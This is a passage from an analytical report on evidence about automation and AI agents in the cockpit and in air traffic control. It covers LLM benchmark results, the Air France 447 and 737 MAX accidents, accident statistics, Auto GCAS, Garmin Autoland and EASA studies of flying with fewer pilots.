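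In another respect, the test may have been too easy, because both handbooks are public and the models may have seen them in training. They might do worse with an unfamiliar aircraft or a recently revised procedure. The captain never questioned an action, pointed out a warning or asked for a change of plan. There might have been fewer failures with a good captain and more with a distracted one.

The 12 models tested did not include any of Anthropic's, and developers have since released stronger models. No results for newer models seem to have appeared by early December 2026, so 72.6% probably underestimates what the best models can now do. The method of scoring whole procedures and repeating each one will stay useful for longer than the ranking.

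### Language models as air traffic controllers

An air traffic controller's instructions can also create or prevent an emergency, and researchers have done some testing of language models in that role. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) had nine models answer a pilot's radio calls from a real flight around San Francisco Bay. The pilot's words were fixed, and the researchers compared each model's replies with the human controller's.

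Their main measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. A common version of the score is:

2 × shared words ÷ (words in the reply + words in the transcript)

Late in the flight, the pilot told the tower from the air that this would be a full-stop landing. The small model Gemma-2-9B replied, "Cessna 715 Mike Tango, taxi to the run-up via zulu." This told the pilot of an airborne aircraft to taxi to the place where pilots test their engines before take-off. The real controller had told the pilot about the traffic ahead. The two messages share six words in order: the four words of the callsign, "to" and "the". The model's reply has 11 words, counting "run-up" as two, and the controller's has 20. The score is twice the number of shared words divided by the total, 12 ÷ 31, or 0.39. That is higher than the 0.31 averaged by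 the best combination of model and set-up in the study.

Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, cleared the aircraft to land on runway 31. A human expert and a language model acting as judge both gave this reply full marks, but the same formula gives it only 0.34, less than the dangerous reply. Similarity to the transcript is a weak measure of safety because a wrong instruction that repeats the callsign and a few common words can score higher than a correct one phrased differently. A single wrong word can also make an instruction unsafe even when the rest matches.

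ROUGE-L was still useful for ranking the models. Its average scores for the nine models correlated strongly with the judge's (0.93), but its scores for individual messages correlated less well with the judge's (0.52) and with those of the human expert, who rated 180 messages (0.34). A developer could reasonably use ROUGE-L to choose between models, but not to decide whether a message is safe to send.

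The judge gave the models about 4.1 out of 5 for handling callsigns and for brevity, but only 2.1 for operational correctness. The expert was more lenient but found the same pattern, although this was someone who could see the judge's scores while rating. Some wrong answers were unavoidable because the models had no information about traffic or weather. But the wrong answers often sounded competent, which is the danger Endsley saw in fluent answers.

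With the longest and strictest set of instructions, the models began to answer "Roger" when the pilot needed a clearance, and each such reply in the record made the next more likely. Replacing their earlier replies with the real controller's words largely restored their performance. An agent on a long flight could have the same problem if it treats its own earlier statements as facts.

### Safe outcomes and safe methods

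Simulators can measure safety more directly, by counting events such as near collisions. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026) used this approach to test language models on keeping small drones apart. The original model had many near collisions, and further training on examples that reflected human choices made it much safer.

In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) assessed two agents on exercises from the basic course for British trainee controllers. Neither agent was a language model. One followed rules drawn from experts, and the other searched for efficient routes. Instructors watched each agent handle three half-hour exercises and graded it much as they would a student.

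Both agents kept aircraft at least the required 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, but both received an unsatisfactory grade for safety. Trainees learn to give instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing more, but the agents sometimes left aircraft on paths that were safe only if another instruction arrived in time. After revisions, the rule-based agent passed in controlling, planning and coordination but still failed in safety.

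A cockpit agent that leaves a hazard in place, intending to correct it later, may complete every flight safely until it fails before making the correction. The pilot who takes over then inherits the hazard. AeroCopilotBench catches some of these hazards because it checks every action as well as the final state, but it can penalise only the dangers in the handbooks that were identified and turned into rules.

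## Accident reports and service records

Accident reports can show in detail how real crews responded when automation failed, but they cover only flights that ended in accidents. Service records also cover flights that ended safely, but contain less information about why they did. Nearly all of this evidence comes from conventional automation, because cognitive agents have hardly any service record yet.

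### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. Search teams recovered its flight recorders 23 months later. The BEA, France's accident investigation authority, used them to reconstruct the flight's last minutes almost second by second in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

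The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet at night. The captain had gone to rest about ten minutes earlier, leaving two copilots at the controls. Ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air so that computers can work out the speed. The speed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected, and then the automatic thrust control did too. The flight controls also switched to a back-up mode with no protection against a stall, the loss of lift that occurs when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle.

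| Time since the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The pilot flying took control and began to raise the nose. The stall warning soon sounded twice, briefly. |
| 11 seconds | The pilot monitoring said that they had lost the speeds. |
| 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display was correct again. The aircraft was climbing and had lost about 50 knots. |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning returned and sounded for 54 seconds. The pilot flying selected full thrust and kept raising the nose. |
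| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain came back. The aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hit the sea. |

The pilot's takeover turned a brief fault into a stall. Ice made the speed displays wrong for little more than a minute at most, and the engines worked throughout. When the BEA simulated the first part of the event without the pilot's inputs, the aircraft rolled slowly to the left, but its pitch and height changed little.

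### Skill, displays and training

The pilot flying moved the stick almost from one side to the other and raised the nose to 11 degrees within about ten seconds. The resulting climb, at up to 7,000 feet per minute, slowed the aircraft. The BEA attributes the first reaction to surprise and to a lack of practice at flying by hand at high altitude, where the margin before a stall is small. It could not establish why the pilot kept the nose up. Possible reasons include fear of flying too fast and an earlier wish to climb above the clouds.

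The Air France 447 crash is weaker evidence of lost skill than it may seem, because neither copilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude and they may never have had the skill. However, an internal Air France review found that some long-haul and newly trained pilots flew poorly. The finding about long-haul pilots fits the simulator comparisons of long-haul and short-haul pilots.

The displays made the fault hard to identify. The computers had detected the sudden drop in several speed measurements, but the screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change in the flight controls. It also showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have led the crew to think the danger was flying too fast.

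The flight director made this worse. Its bars vanished and reappeared several times, and for about ten seconds they were set to a climb of 6,000 feet per minute. The BEA thinks the pilot may have followed the bars, and may have found them more believable because they came back.

The stall warning consisted of a voice and a sound, with no matching visual display. An altitude alert had already sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning began. Later, the stall warning stopped while the aircraft was deeply stalled, because the computers rejected the readings it depended on when the measured speed was below 60 knots. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning returned. At least twice, the pilot reacted by raising the nose again, and the warning stopped.

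Both copilots had practised handling unreliable airspeed in a simulator a few months earlier, but without the stream of failure messages they now faced. Their stall exercises were at about 10,000 feet, and they knew the warning was coming. Neither had specific training in working as a crew of two copilots while the captain rested.

The BEA does not estimate how much each factor contributed, and one flight does not provide enough evidence to separate them. Either a clear message or better training might have made up for the lack of the other.

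The BEA studied 13 other, partly comparable cases in which an A330 or the similar A340 lost reliable airspeed in cruise. The autopilot disconnected every time. The BEA found no sign that any crew applied the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and four crews did not recognise the problem. The stall warning sounded in nine cases, and crews often thought it was false. Yet all 13 aircraft stayed within their limits, and their altitude varied by only about 1,000 feet, apart from deliberate descents.

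Other crews were therefore confused, like the crew of Air France 447, but did not make a similar long climb. One failure in 14 such takeovers is not a reliable rate, because the BEA left out known events with too little data, and crews whose instruments soon recovered may not have reported anything. Still, the 13 other flights are evidence against the idea that pilots are generally helpless when an autopilot disconnects at high altitude. They also show that a procedure can appear to protect crews who are actually protected by changing very little.

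### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the automation kept counteracting the pilots' inputs, whereas on Air France 447 it disconnected at a bad moment. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

Both aircraft had a new function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), meant to make the MAX handle acceptably when its nose was high. If a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It activated only when the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, so disconnecting the autopilot did not stop it.

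The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Indonesian investigators concluded that it relied too heavily on a single sensor, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). The value of a second sensor is easy to calculate. Suppose that a sensor gives a false high reading on one flight in 100,000. If MCAS needed two independent sensors to agree, the chance of a false activation would be at most:

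1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1/10,000,000,000

Real sensors may not be independent, however. Ice disrupted Air France 447's three speed measurements within seconds of one another.

Pilots could manage a single push from MCAS. But if they countered it with the electric trim switches, MCAS waited five seconds after they stopped and pushed again if the angle-of-attack reading was still high. Each push could last up to about ten seconds and moved the tail faster than the pilots' switches could move it back. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times. The captain countered it repeatedly, then handed control to the first officer, who trimmed back less each time.

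World of Aviation reprints the contributing factors from the Indonesian final report. They show how the design depended on what pilots would do:

- Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement of the tail and stop it with an existing procedure. The assumption was consistent with industry guidelines but turned out to be wrong.
- Boeing did not fully examine what else a false reading would do in the cockpit. It also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, and made the two pilots' speed and altitude displays disagree.
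- On the strength of this analysis, Boeing considered a single sensor acceptable.
- The manuals and training did not explain MCAS, so the Lion Air pilots had no way of knowing what was moving the tail.
- An alert that should have appeared when the two sensors disagreed did not work on this aircraft, or on most others of its type.

This illustrates Bainbridge's claim that designers' errors create problems for operators. The error lay partly in what the designers assumed about pilots. The BEA had made a similar point about Air France 447, reporting that engineers had classed a total loss of airspeed information as "major" based on assumptions about crews' behaviour that proved wrong in the accident.

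The Lion Air crash had causes besides the aircraft's design. A workshop had miscalibrated the replacement sensor, and nobody detected the error. AVweb's *Lion Air* (2019) also lists poor crew performance and lapses in training and maintenance among the investigators' findings. The previous evening, another crew had encountered the same fault on the same aircraft. With the help of a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the electric trim and landed safely. They did not fully record what had happened, so the next crew had less information.

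The Ethiopian crew had more information, because Boeing had told airlines about MCAS after the first crash. They also switched off the electric trim. But the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air on the tail. When they switched the electric trim back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Investigators disagree about the crash of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 registered ET-AVJ. In its *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau gave MCAS's repeated nose-down commands as the probable cause and called its activation unrecoverable. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) replied that the angle-of-attack sensor had failed because an object, most likely a bird, broke off its vane. In comments that AVweb published in *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation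 Authority On Max Crash Final Report*, the board agreed that MCAS was part of the cause. But it argued that the crew could have recovered by following the existing procedures correctly, and criticised how the airline had prepared its pilots.

The two positions are closer than they seem. A very well-prepared crew might have saved the aircraft, but it was still a mistake to let one broken vane create an emergency that required such a crew. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both sensors, act only once per event, and leave the pilots enough control to overcome it.

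### Wrong, strong and silent

Researchers in human factors call automation like MCAS "wrong, strong and silent". It is wrong when it acts on a false model of the world, strong when it has the authority to control the aircraft, and silent when the crew cannot easily see what it is doing or will do next. It is often also hard to redirect, as the Ethiopian crew found.

The idea goes back to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1950 about literal-minded machines. Such a machine responds correctly to the situation it was designed to recognise but cannot detect when it is in a different one. Pushing the nose down would have been sensible if the Lion Air aircraft had really been close to a stall, so some people claimed that the automation had not failed. That claim makes sense only if "the automation" means the software alone, without its sensor, its alerts or the pilots' means of stopping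 it.

Air France 447 only partly fits the description of automation as "strong and silent". Its autopilot was not strong, since it disconnected when the airspeed readings disagreed, but it gave the crew almost no explanation. The cases suggest different remedies, because the A330 crew needed a diagnosis and the 737 crews needed the automation to stop.

A cognitive agent might have helped both. It could compare a suspicious sensor with the aircraft's pitch, thrust and satellite position, tell the crew which reading to ignore, and remind them of the right procedure. But an agent can also take information too literally. If it diverts to an airport because of an outdated runway report, the result may be dangerous even if every later step of its plan is reasonable. An agent with a broader understanding should make fewer such mistakes, but that would also encourage airlines to give it more authority.

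Some researchers therefore want engineers to treat this kind of misbehaviour as a leading risk in any automation with high authority, instead of fixing each case after an accident. This is a persuasive design rule, since engineers cannot list every way a sensor or database might give a machine wrong information, but the argument is much less certain as a prediction of how often disasters will happen, because its evidence consists mainly of disasters.

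### What accident reports leave out

Investigators choose their cases by outcome. If the Lion Air aircraft had not crashed, the crew that flew it safely the evening before would probably have attracted little attention. A researcher who read only about the crash would know that a crew could fail to handle the fault, but not how many crews would have coped.

Accidents that automation prevented are even harder to find. Suppose a protection system prevents nine accidents and causes one. The nine flights land normally, perhaps without anyone realising how close they came to an accident, while the tenth leads to a report of several hundred pages. An archive of such reports would make the system look harmful even though it prevented eight more accidents than it caused.

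Hindsight can also bias how people judge a crew. Anyone who reads about Air France 447 knows that the speed readings were about to return and that the stall warning was real, but the copilots did not. To limit this bias, the BEA's human-factors group asked whether another crew would have responded in the same way. The 13 other flights helped answer this, because their crews had also ignored the procedure and doubted the stall warning. Few investigations have so many similar flights to draw on.

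Accident reports are most useful for showing how a failure happened and for refuting assumptions. One crash is enough to disprove the assumption that pilots will always respond to a fault as the designer expected. But accident reports do not provide the automation's failure rate, which the risk formula introduced earlier also requires.

### Accident rates by generation

Accident rates take uneventful flights into account. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025* (2026) divides jet airliners into four generations by technology. The table compares the latest two, using ten-year averages up to the end of 2025. A hull loss is an accident that destroys an aircraft or damages it too badly to be worth repairing.

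| | Third generation | Fourth generation |
|---|---|---|
| Main new technology | Electronic displays and flight management computers | Fly-by-wire controls with flight-envelope protection |
| Fatal accidents per million flights | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Hull losses per million flights | 0.44 | 0.10 |

The fourth generation, which is more automated, has lower accident rates, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that automation has made flying more dangerous overall. The difference is largest for loss of control in flight, where envelope protection should help most. According to Airbus' *Accident Rates*, fatal accidents of this kind are 91% rarer in the fourth generation, which had none in the last decade. Air France 447 was a fourth-generation aircraft, but it crashed before that decade.

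A decade without an accident does not mean that there is no risk. If the fourth generation made about 150 million flights in that time, a standard rule of thumb gives an upper limit on the true rate, with 95% confidence:

3 ÷ 150 million flights = 0.02 per million flights

The comparison between generations has several weaknesses. Airbus aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025, so the company has an interest in the result. Airbus also counts the 737 MAX as third generation because it lacks full fly-by-wire controls. This is technically defensible, but it assigns two crashes caused by a new automatic function to the older generation. Airbus leaves out the June 2025 crash of a Boeing 787, which killed 260 people, because investigators have not yet established the cause.

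These choices narrow the difference between the generations but do not remove it. If each generation made 150 million flights in the decade, the published rates would correspond to about 21 fatal accidents for the third generation and six for the fourth. Moving the two MAX crashes to the fourth generation and adding the 787 crash would change the totals to 19 and nine, or 0.13 and 0.06 per million flights. The third generation's rate would then be about twice the fourth's, instead of three and a half times.

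A larger problem is that the two generations differ in more than their automation. Older aircraft are worth less, so damage that an airline would repair on a new aircraft can count as a hull loss on an old one. Older aircraft may also fly for different airlines, on different routes and with different maintenance. In 2025, carriers on the safety-audit register of the International Air Transport Association (IATA) had 0.98 accidents per million flights, compared with 2.55 for other carriers, according to *IATA 2025 aviation safety report* (2026). That gap between airlines is about as large as some of the differences between generations.

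The individual accidents also show why an aircraft's generation is a poor stand-in for its automation. All three fatal accidents that Airbus counted in 2025 involved third-generation types. In one, the aircraft collided with a military helicopter. In another, a cargo aircraft ran off the runway and killed two people in a vehicle. In the third, a cargo aircraft crashed during take-off. It is far from clear that envelope protection would have prevented any of them.

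IATA's wider count for 2025 included no loss-of-control accidents and put the overall rate at 1.32 accidents per million flights, AVweb reported in *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*. Two crashes were the main reason deaths rose while the accident rate fell, so one year's death toll is very weak evidence about automation.

Envelope protection has probably contributed to the fall in loss-of-control accidents. But Airbus itself also credits regulation, training and safety culture, and nobody has separated the effects of these four factors.

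### The 2013 working-group report

Ordinary flights provide evidence in addition to accident reports and overall rates. The FAA and the aviation industry set up a joint group to study how pilots manage the flight path with modern systems. Its report, *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (Flight Deck Automation Working Group, 2013), was the first comprehensive review of the subject since 1996 and made 29 findings and 18 recommendations.

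The NBAA (2014), a business aviation association, reports that the group's 34 members used worldwide data from accidents, incidents and normal operations, and interviewed manufacturers, airlines and training organisations. The data from normal operations are especially useful because they include cases where crews noticed a problem and dealt with it before it became an incident.

Two years later, the FAA's human-factors specialist Kathy Abbott summarised the lessons in *Some Lessons Learned About Flight Deck Automated Systems* (2015). She reported that automated systems had contributed significantly to safety, efficiency and precise flying, but that pilots sometimes relied on them too much and hesitated to intervene. Pilots also still confused autopilot modes and made errors programming the flight management computer. The group was also concerned about the decline of pilots' knowledge and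 skills.

These findings agree with several of Bainbridge's predictions. The group also found that pilots frequently reduce risks during normal flights and that the aviation system relies on them to do so, which accident reports tend not to show. This fits Hollnagel and Dekker's argument. An estimate of how many accidents automation would prevent by removing pilots' errors should therefore subtract the accidents that pilots now prevent.

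The report's evidence is limited because different sources record different kinds of problem, and a pilot who never notices a mode error cannot report it. The group could show that such errors persisted, but not whether they would have been more or less common with different automation. The evidence also predates any airline use of cognitive agents.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The accidents that automation prevented can be counted for one military system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It stops fighter aircraft from flying into the ground when the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or concentrating on something else. As the Air Force Research Laboratory explains in *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, the system compares the aircraft's position and path with a digital map of the terrain. If a collision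 is imminent, it recovers the aircraft at the last instant.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, probably an earlier total. The system remains in service, and the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* shows technicians maintaining it in March 2026.

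Counting the crashes a system has prevented usually requires guessing what would have happened without it. For Auto GCAS, that guess is often reliable. Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, describes a trainee who lost consciousness in an F-16 because of the forces in a turn. The system recovered the aircraft, which an unconscious pilot heading for the ground has very little chance of doing.

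The potential benefit is large because this type of accident accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of them. If both figures are right, it could prevent about 74% of all F-16 pilot deaths:

0.75 × 0.98 ≈ 0.74

The 98% is a developer's estimate, and the number of saves alone cannot confirm it. We would also need to know how many times the system failed to act when it should have, and how many times it made an unnecessary recovery.

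Auto GCAS is strong automation, as MCAS was, but a mistaken activation usually does less harm. An unnecessary pull-up at a safe speed would interrupt the flight, whereas an unnecessary push downwards soon after take-off can destroy the aircraft. Auto GCAS also leaves normal flying to the pilot, who therefore loses little practice. It supports Young and Stanton's suggestion that designers should automate a task completely once a machine can do it reliably. However, its task is a single manoeuvre lasting seconds, so it cannot show that the same approach would work for choosing an airport.

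### The first emergency use of Autoland

Garmin's Autoland comes closer to a cognitive agent. This emergency system for small aircraft takes over if the pilot cannot fly. It selects an airport, broadcasts what it is doing to air traffic control, flies there, lands and stops on the runway. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start automatically.

Garmin's Autoland was first used in an emergency on 20 December 2025, Garmin confirmed to ABC News in *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (2025). A Beechcraft King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet. The pilots put on oxygen masks and lost contact with controllers, and Autoland activated automatically. The pilots were conscious and could have switched it off. According to FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real-World Test*, they chose to monitor it because the flying conditions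 were complex. Autoland landed the plane safely near Denver.

Autoland's one error was to report "pilot incapacitation" in its automated radio calls. According to Particle.news' *Garmin Autoland Executes First Real‑World Emergency Landing on King Air in Colorado*, the aircraft's operator later said that neither pilot was incapacitated. Autoland had responded to the loss of pressure as its designers intended, without information about the pilots' condition. In that sense it was both wrong and strong, but it was not silent, the pilots could stop it, and its plan was suitable whether or not they could fly.

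The successful Autoland flight is encouraging evidence that automation can take an aircraft from an emergency to the runway. But one flight is weak evidence of how reliable the system is, because even if Autoland's chance of success were only 5%, it would have a 5% chance of producing this result. Garmin's tests and certification provide much better evidence.

The pilots also watched a system that worked and never had to take over, so nobody knows how well they would have done if it had stopped halfway through the approach. The good outcome does not show whether they used sound judgement in leaving it on or relied on it without being able to assess its plan.

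### Which evidence applies to cognitive agents

The systems in these records differ in how much they interpret and plan:

| System | Type | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| A330 autopilot and flight controls | Conventional automation | Follow set targets and limits, and change mode when the speed readings disagree |
| MCAS | Conventional automation | Moved the tail when one sensor passed a threshold |
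| Auto GCAS | Conventional automation | Compares the flight path with a terrain map and performs one type of recovery |
| Garmin Autoland | Partly resembles a cognitive agent | Chooses an airport and carries out a plan to land there, within a narrow task |

Autoland assesses a situation in light of a goal and carries out a plan, but it has only one goal and does not discuss alternatives with the pilots. It also cannot work out what an unfamiliar combination of failures means for the flight. Its service record is therefore not evidence for claims about a language model that diagnoses faults and recommends diversions.

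Evidence about how people work with automation carries over to cognitive agents more easily than evidence about the automation's reliability. Surprise, poor displays and untested assumptions about pilots could cause trouble with any machine that needs a human to take over. The low accident rate of fly-by-wire airliners reflects decades of work on particular systems with fixed rules, so it is not evidence that an agent in the same cockpit would be as reliable.

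An agent would need a long service record of its own. By the rule of thumb used above, airlines would have to fly three million flights without an accident caused by the agent to show, with 95% confidence, that it causes fewer than one per million flights. An airline with 1,000 flights a day would need more than eight years, and would probably update the software several times before then. Less serious events would provide evidence sooner. If airlines recorded every plan the agent proposed, every plan a crew rejected and every takeover, including those on flights that ended normally, they could find out within months how often the agent was wrong and whether crews noticed.

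## Regulators' evidence on smaller crews and cockpit AI

A new cockpit system has no service record when its maker first asks for approval, so a regulator has to judge it on other evidence. In Europe, proposals to fly airliners with fewer pilots have produced a lot of this evidence. It is relevant to cognitive agents because machines would have to do part of the second pilot's work, while that pilot sleeps during the cruise (eMCO) or for the whole flight (single-pilot operations).

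EASA commissioned a study of both ideas from a group led by NLR, the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, with DLR among its members. EASA's *Extended Minimum Crew Operations and Single Pilot Operations Safety Risk Assessment Framework*, a project leaflet, gives a budget of €930,000. The group published its final reports in June 2025. They express the contractors' opinion and do not commit EASA.

### How the study worked

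European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in jets and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. One pilot may be alone at the controls while the other takes a toilet break or a "controlled rest", a nap of up to 45 minutes. The rested pilot then needs 20 minutes to recover before taking control. An eMCO period would last 120 to 150 minutes, and airlines would plan flights around it.

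Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, examined what would change in about two dozen situations, such as a fuel leak or a sick passenger, if one pilot were asleep. They drew on literature reviews, industry interviews, a survey and two simulator experiments.

Roelen, Simons and colleagues (2024) surveyed pilots through airlines and pilots' unions for four weeks in late 2023 and analysed 6,300 responses in *Report on pilot incapacitation management*. The sample is large, but pilots with strong views on smaller crews may have been more likely to answer.

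The experiments were much smaller. Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025) studied sleep and fatigue in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*. Niedermeier and Buch (2025) studied workload and decisions in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*.

| | Airbus A320 simulator | Airbus A350 simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Fischer and colleagues | Niedermeier and Buch |
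| Crews | Five, of ten planned | Nine |
| Pilot flying alone | The captain | Usually a first officer |
| Pilot resting | Slept in the cockpit seat | Waited outside, awake |
| Events | Airport closure, then an engine fire | A sick passenger on one flight, two hydraulic failures on another |

Neither experiment tested the same events with crews in which both pilots had been on duty throughout. The results can therefore show what goes wrong when one pilot flies alone, but not how much less often those problems would occur with two pilots on duty.

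### Alone in the cruise

The A320 pilots arrived at 3 a.m. after sleeping an average of 3.6 hours. The simulated flight began at 6 a.m., and half an hour later the first officer began a rest period, leaving the captain to fly alone. In two of the five crews, the rest period lasted the planned two and a half hours. In the other three, the experimenters ended it after 67 minutes.

Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while alone. After 90 minutes, the two who flew the full period rated their sleepiness at 8 or 9 on a nine-point scale and their boredom at 6 out of 7. Both gave their workload the lowest possible rating. Several captains thought they had briefly nodded off. One suggested that a tired pilot who had been flying alone might be a bigger problem in an emergency than a colleague who had just woken up.

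This is the monitoring job that Bainbridge described, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of being alone from that of a very early start. The captains also had to go without the coffee and food they would normally use to stay alert. Company may help, since one captain became less sleepy when the first officer returned to duty and attributed this partly to no longer being alone.

The lone pilot also has to stay strapped in. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet breaks on average, so many would struggle to stay seated for two and a half hours. Some participants considered this harder to manage than the fatigue.

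### Noticing that a pilot is unfit

Incapacitation ranges from sudden death to a state in which a pilot seems normal but thinks poorly. Roelen and colleagues cite a rate of up to 0.45 medical incapacitations per million flight hours. If that rate applied to the pilot at the controls, and each flight had five hours with one pilot alone, it would happen about once in 440,000 flights:

1 ÷ (0.45/1,000,000 × 5) ≈ 440,000

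Milder impairment is far more common. Pilots in the survey reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025, *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*). The survey did not define the term, so the answers probably include ordinary tiredness. They also leave out cases that the other pilot missed. The two rates therefore measure different things, but a replacement for the second pilot would still have to recognise a drowsy or confused pilot much more often than an unconscious one.

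Zon and Roelen take their benchmark from a 1971 simulation in which pilots pretended to be subtly incapacitated. Their colleagues needed between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice, and 90 seconds on average. A colleague can see closing eyes, sweating or a change in skin colour, and can ask a question and judge the answer. The proposed substitutes each have a weakness:

- Cameras can measure how far the eyelids close, but may be unreliable in some light or when the pilot wears sunglasses.
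- Sensors on the body could measure heart or brain activity, but pilots are unlikely to accept them.
- Software could look for illogical control inputs, but a pilot in cruise may make no inputs for a long time.
- A device could require the pilot to respond at intervals, as some trains do, but it might interrupt other work or raise false alarms.
- Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but they might miss subtle signs, and cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

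If a pilot is equally likely to fall ill at any moment between two such visits, the average delay is seven and a half minutes, five times the benchmark.

One simulation from more than fifty years ago is a weak basis for a safety standard. Even if a detector matched its 90 seconds, eMCO would not be equal to today's cockpit, because the resting pilot would have to wake up first, whereas today the person who notices the problem can take control at once. But an aircraft in steady cruise on autopilot can often fly for several minutes without pilot intervention, so a slower detector might be good enough if the automation could reliably keep the aircraft safe in the meantime. Simons et al. (2025) make eMCO conditional on both reliable monitoring of the pilot and new automation to protect the flight until the resting pilot can take over.

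Work on combining pilot monitoring with automatic landing is at an early stage. CORDIS describes a European project, led by Collins Aerospace, to develop a system that would monitor the pilot and automatically fly the aircraft back and land it. The project aims for level 2 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, at which a concept has been formulated but there is no working product.

### Checking decisions

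A second pilot also checks what the first one does. In one of the A350 scenarios, a passenger fell ill near Lisbon while the captain was away. The passenger got worse, seemed to recover, and then had a heart attack. Meanwhile, bad weather closed Lisbon airport.

One first officer chose Lisbon without noticing the closure. The crew found the mistake only when the captain returned and the two reviewed the decision together, and they diverted to Faro instead. In another crew, the returning captain was the first to propose Lisbon and overlooked the closure. Being alone was therefore not the only cause of such mistakes, but having a second pilot gave the crew another chance to find them.

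In the 18 simulated flights, first officers chose an airport eight times before the captain was allowed to take part, and the crews later changed four of these choices. Some changes may have reflected a preference for a longer runway or better weather, so they cannot all be counted as corrected errors.

The first officers also had to decide when to wake the captain, a decision that does not arise when both pilots are on duty. Four called the captain back after the first or second report from the cabin. The other five waited until a doctor asked for an immediate landing, and tended to have a higher workload as a result. Some participants said they would have waited longer on a real flight, because interrupting a planned rest could disrupt the remaining schedule. A rule to call for help when the workload becomes too high depends on the pilot foreseeing this early enough.

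In the other scenario, one hydraulic system overheated about ten minutes after the captain left, and another lost fluid just as the captain returned. Every first officer switched off the correct pumps. They rated their mental workload at a median of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 3.0 in the medical scenario, but individual ratings ranged from 0 to 10. One first officer accidentally disconnected the autopilot and noticed only because this set off another warning.

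Several pilots said the double failure was manageable in the A350 because its autopilot kept working and its checklists were clear, and that it would have been much harder to handle in an older Airbus. Flying alone therefore depends heavily on the automation still working after a failure, so Zon and Roelen treat a working autopilot after a system failure as a precondition for eMCO.

The participants missed having someone to check their work, and some suggested software that would propose alternate airports as a second opinion. Such software would closely resemble the agent in the hydraulic failure example. In the diversion experiment described earlier, however, some pilots who received recommendations failed to consider a traffic problem that the software had no information about. In a crew of two, one pilot may still think of what the agent has left out, but a pilot flying alone could end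 up with the agent as both the source of the plan and the only check on it.

Zon and Roelen expect that an aircraft could automatically check some predictable tasks, such as the entry of a landing calculation, but not every task or decision. The lone pilot would have to check the rest of their own work, and a pilot who has misunderstood a situation may well misunderstand it again when checking.

### Waking up to an emergency

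People think less clearly just after waking, a state called sleep inertia. The study's literature review found that it can last up to 35 minutes. A pilot woken for an emergency could be impaired by sleep inertia and would not know what had happened since the rest began.

For the three A320 crews whose rest was cut short, an engine caught fire about four minutes after the first officer woke up. For the other two crews, the same fire started about 40 minutes after the planned end of the rest.

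| Average time after the fire began | Rest cut short (three crews) | Rest completed (two crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Crew pressed the engine fire button | 1.0 minutes | 0.9 minutes |
| Crew released the first extinguisher | 1.2 minutes | 1.0 minutes |
| Fire warning cleared | 6.1 minutes | 2.3 minutes |

The urgent steps took about the same time in both groups. The times in the last row differ mainly because one crew needed 11 minutes for that step, which Fischer and colleagues do not regard as time-critical. But in one of the three interrupted crews, the first officer did not feel fit to act, so the captain did both pilots' work.

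This result is only mildly reassuring. With five crews, the researchers could not run significance tests. The first officers whose sleep they could measure had woken from light sleep in the morning, when sleep inertia should be milder than after deep sleep at night. The experiment also measured speed, which sleep inertia generally affects less than accuracy. It provides little evidence about the harder part of the emergency, deciding where to land.

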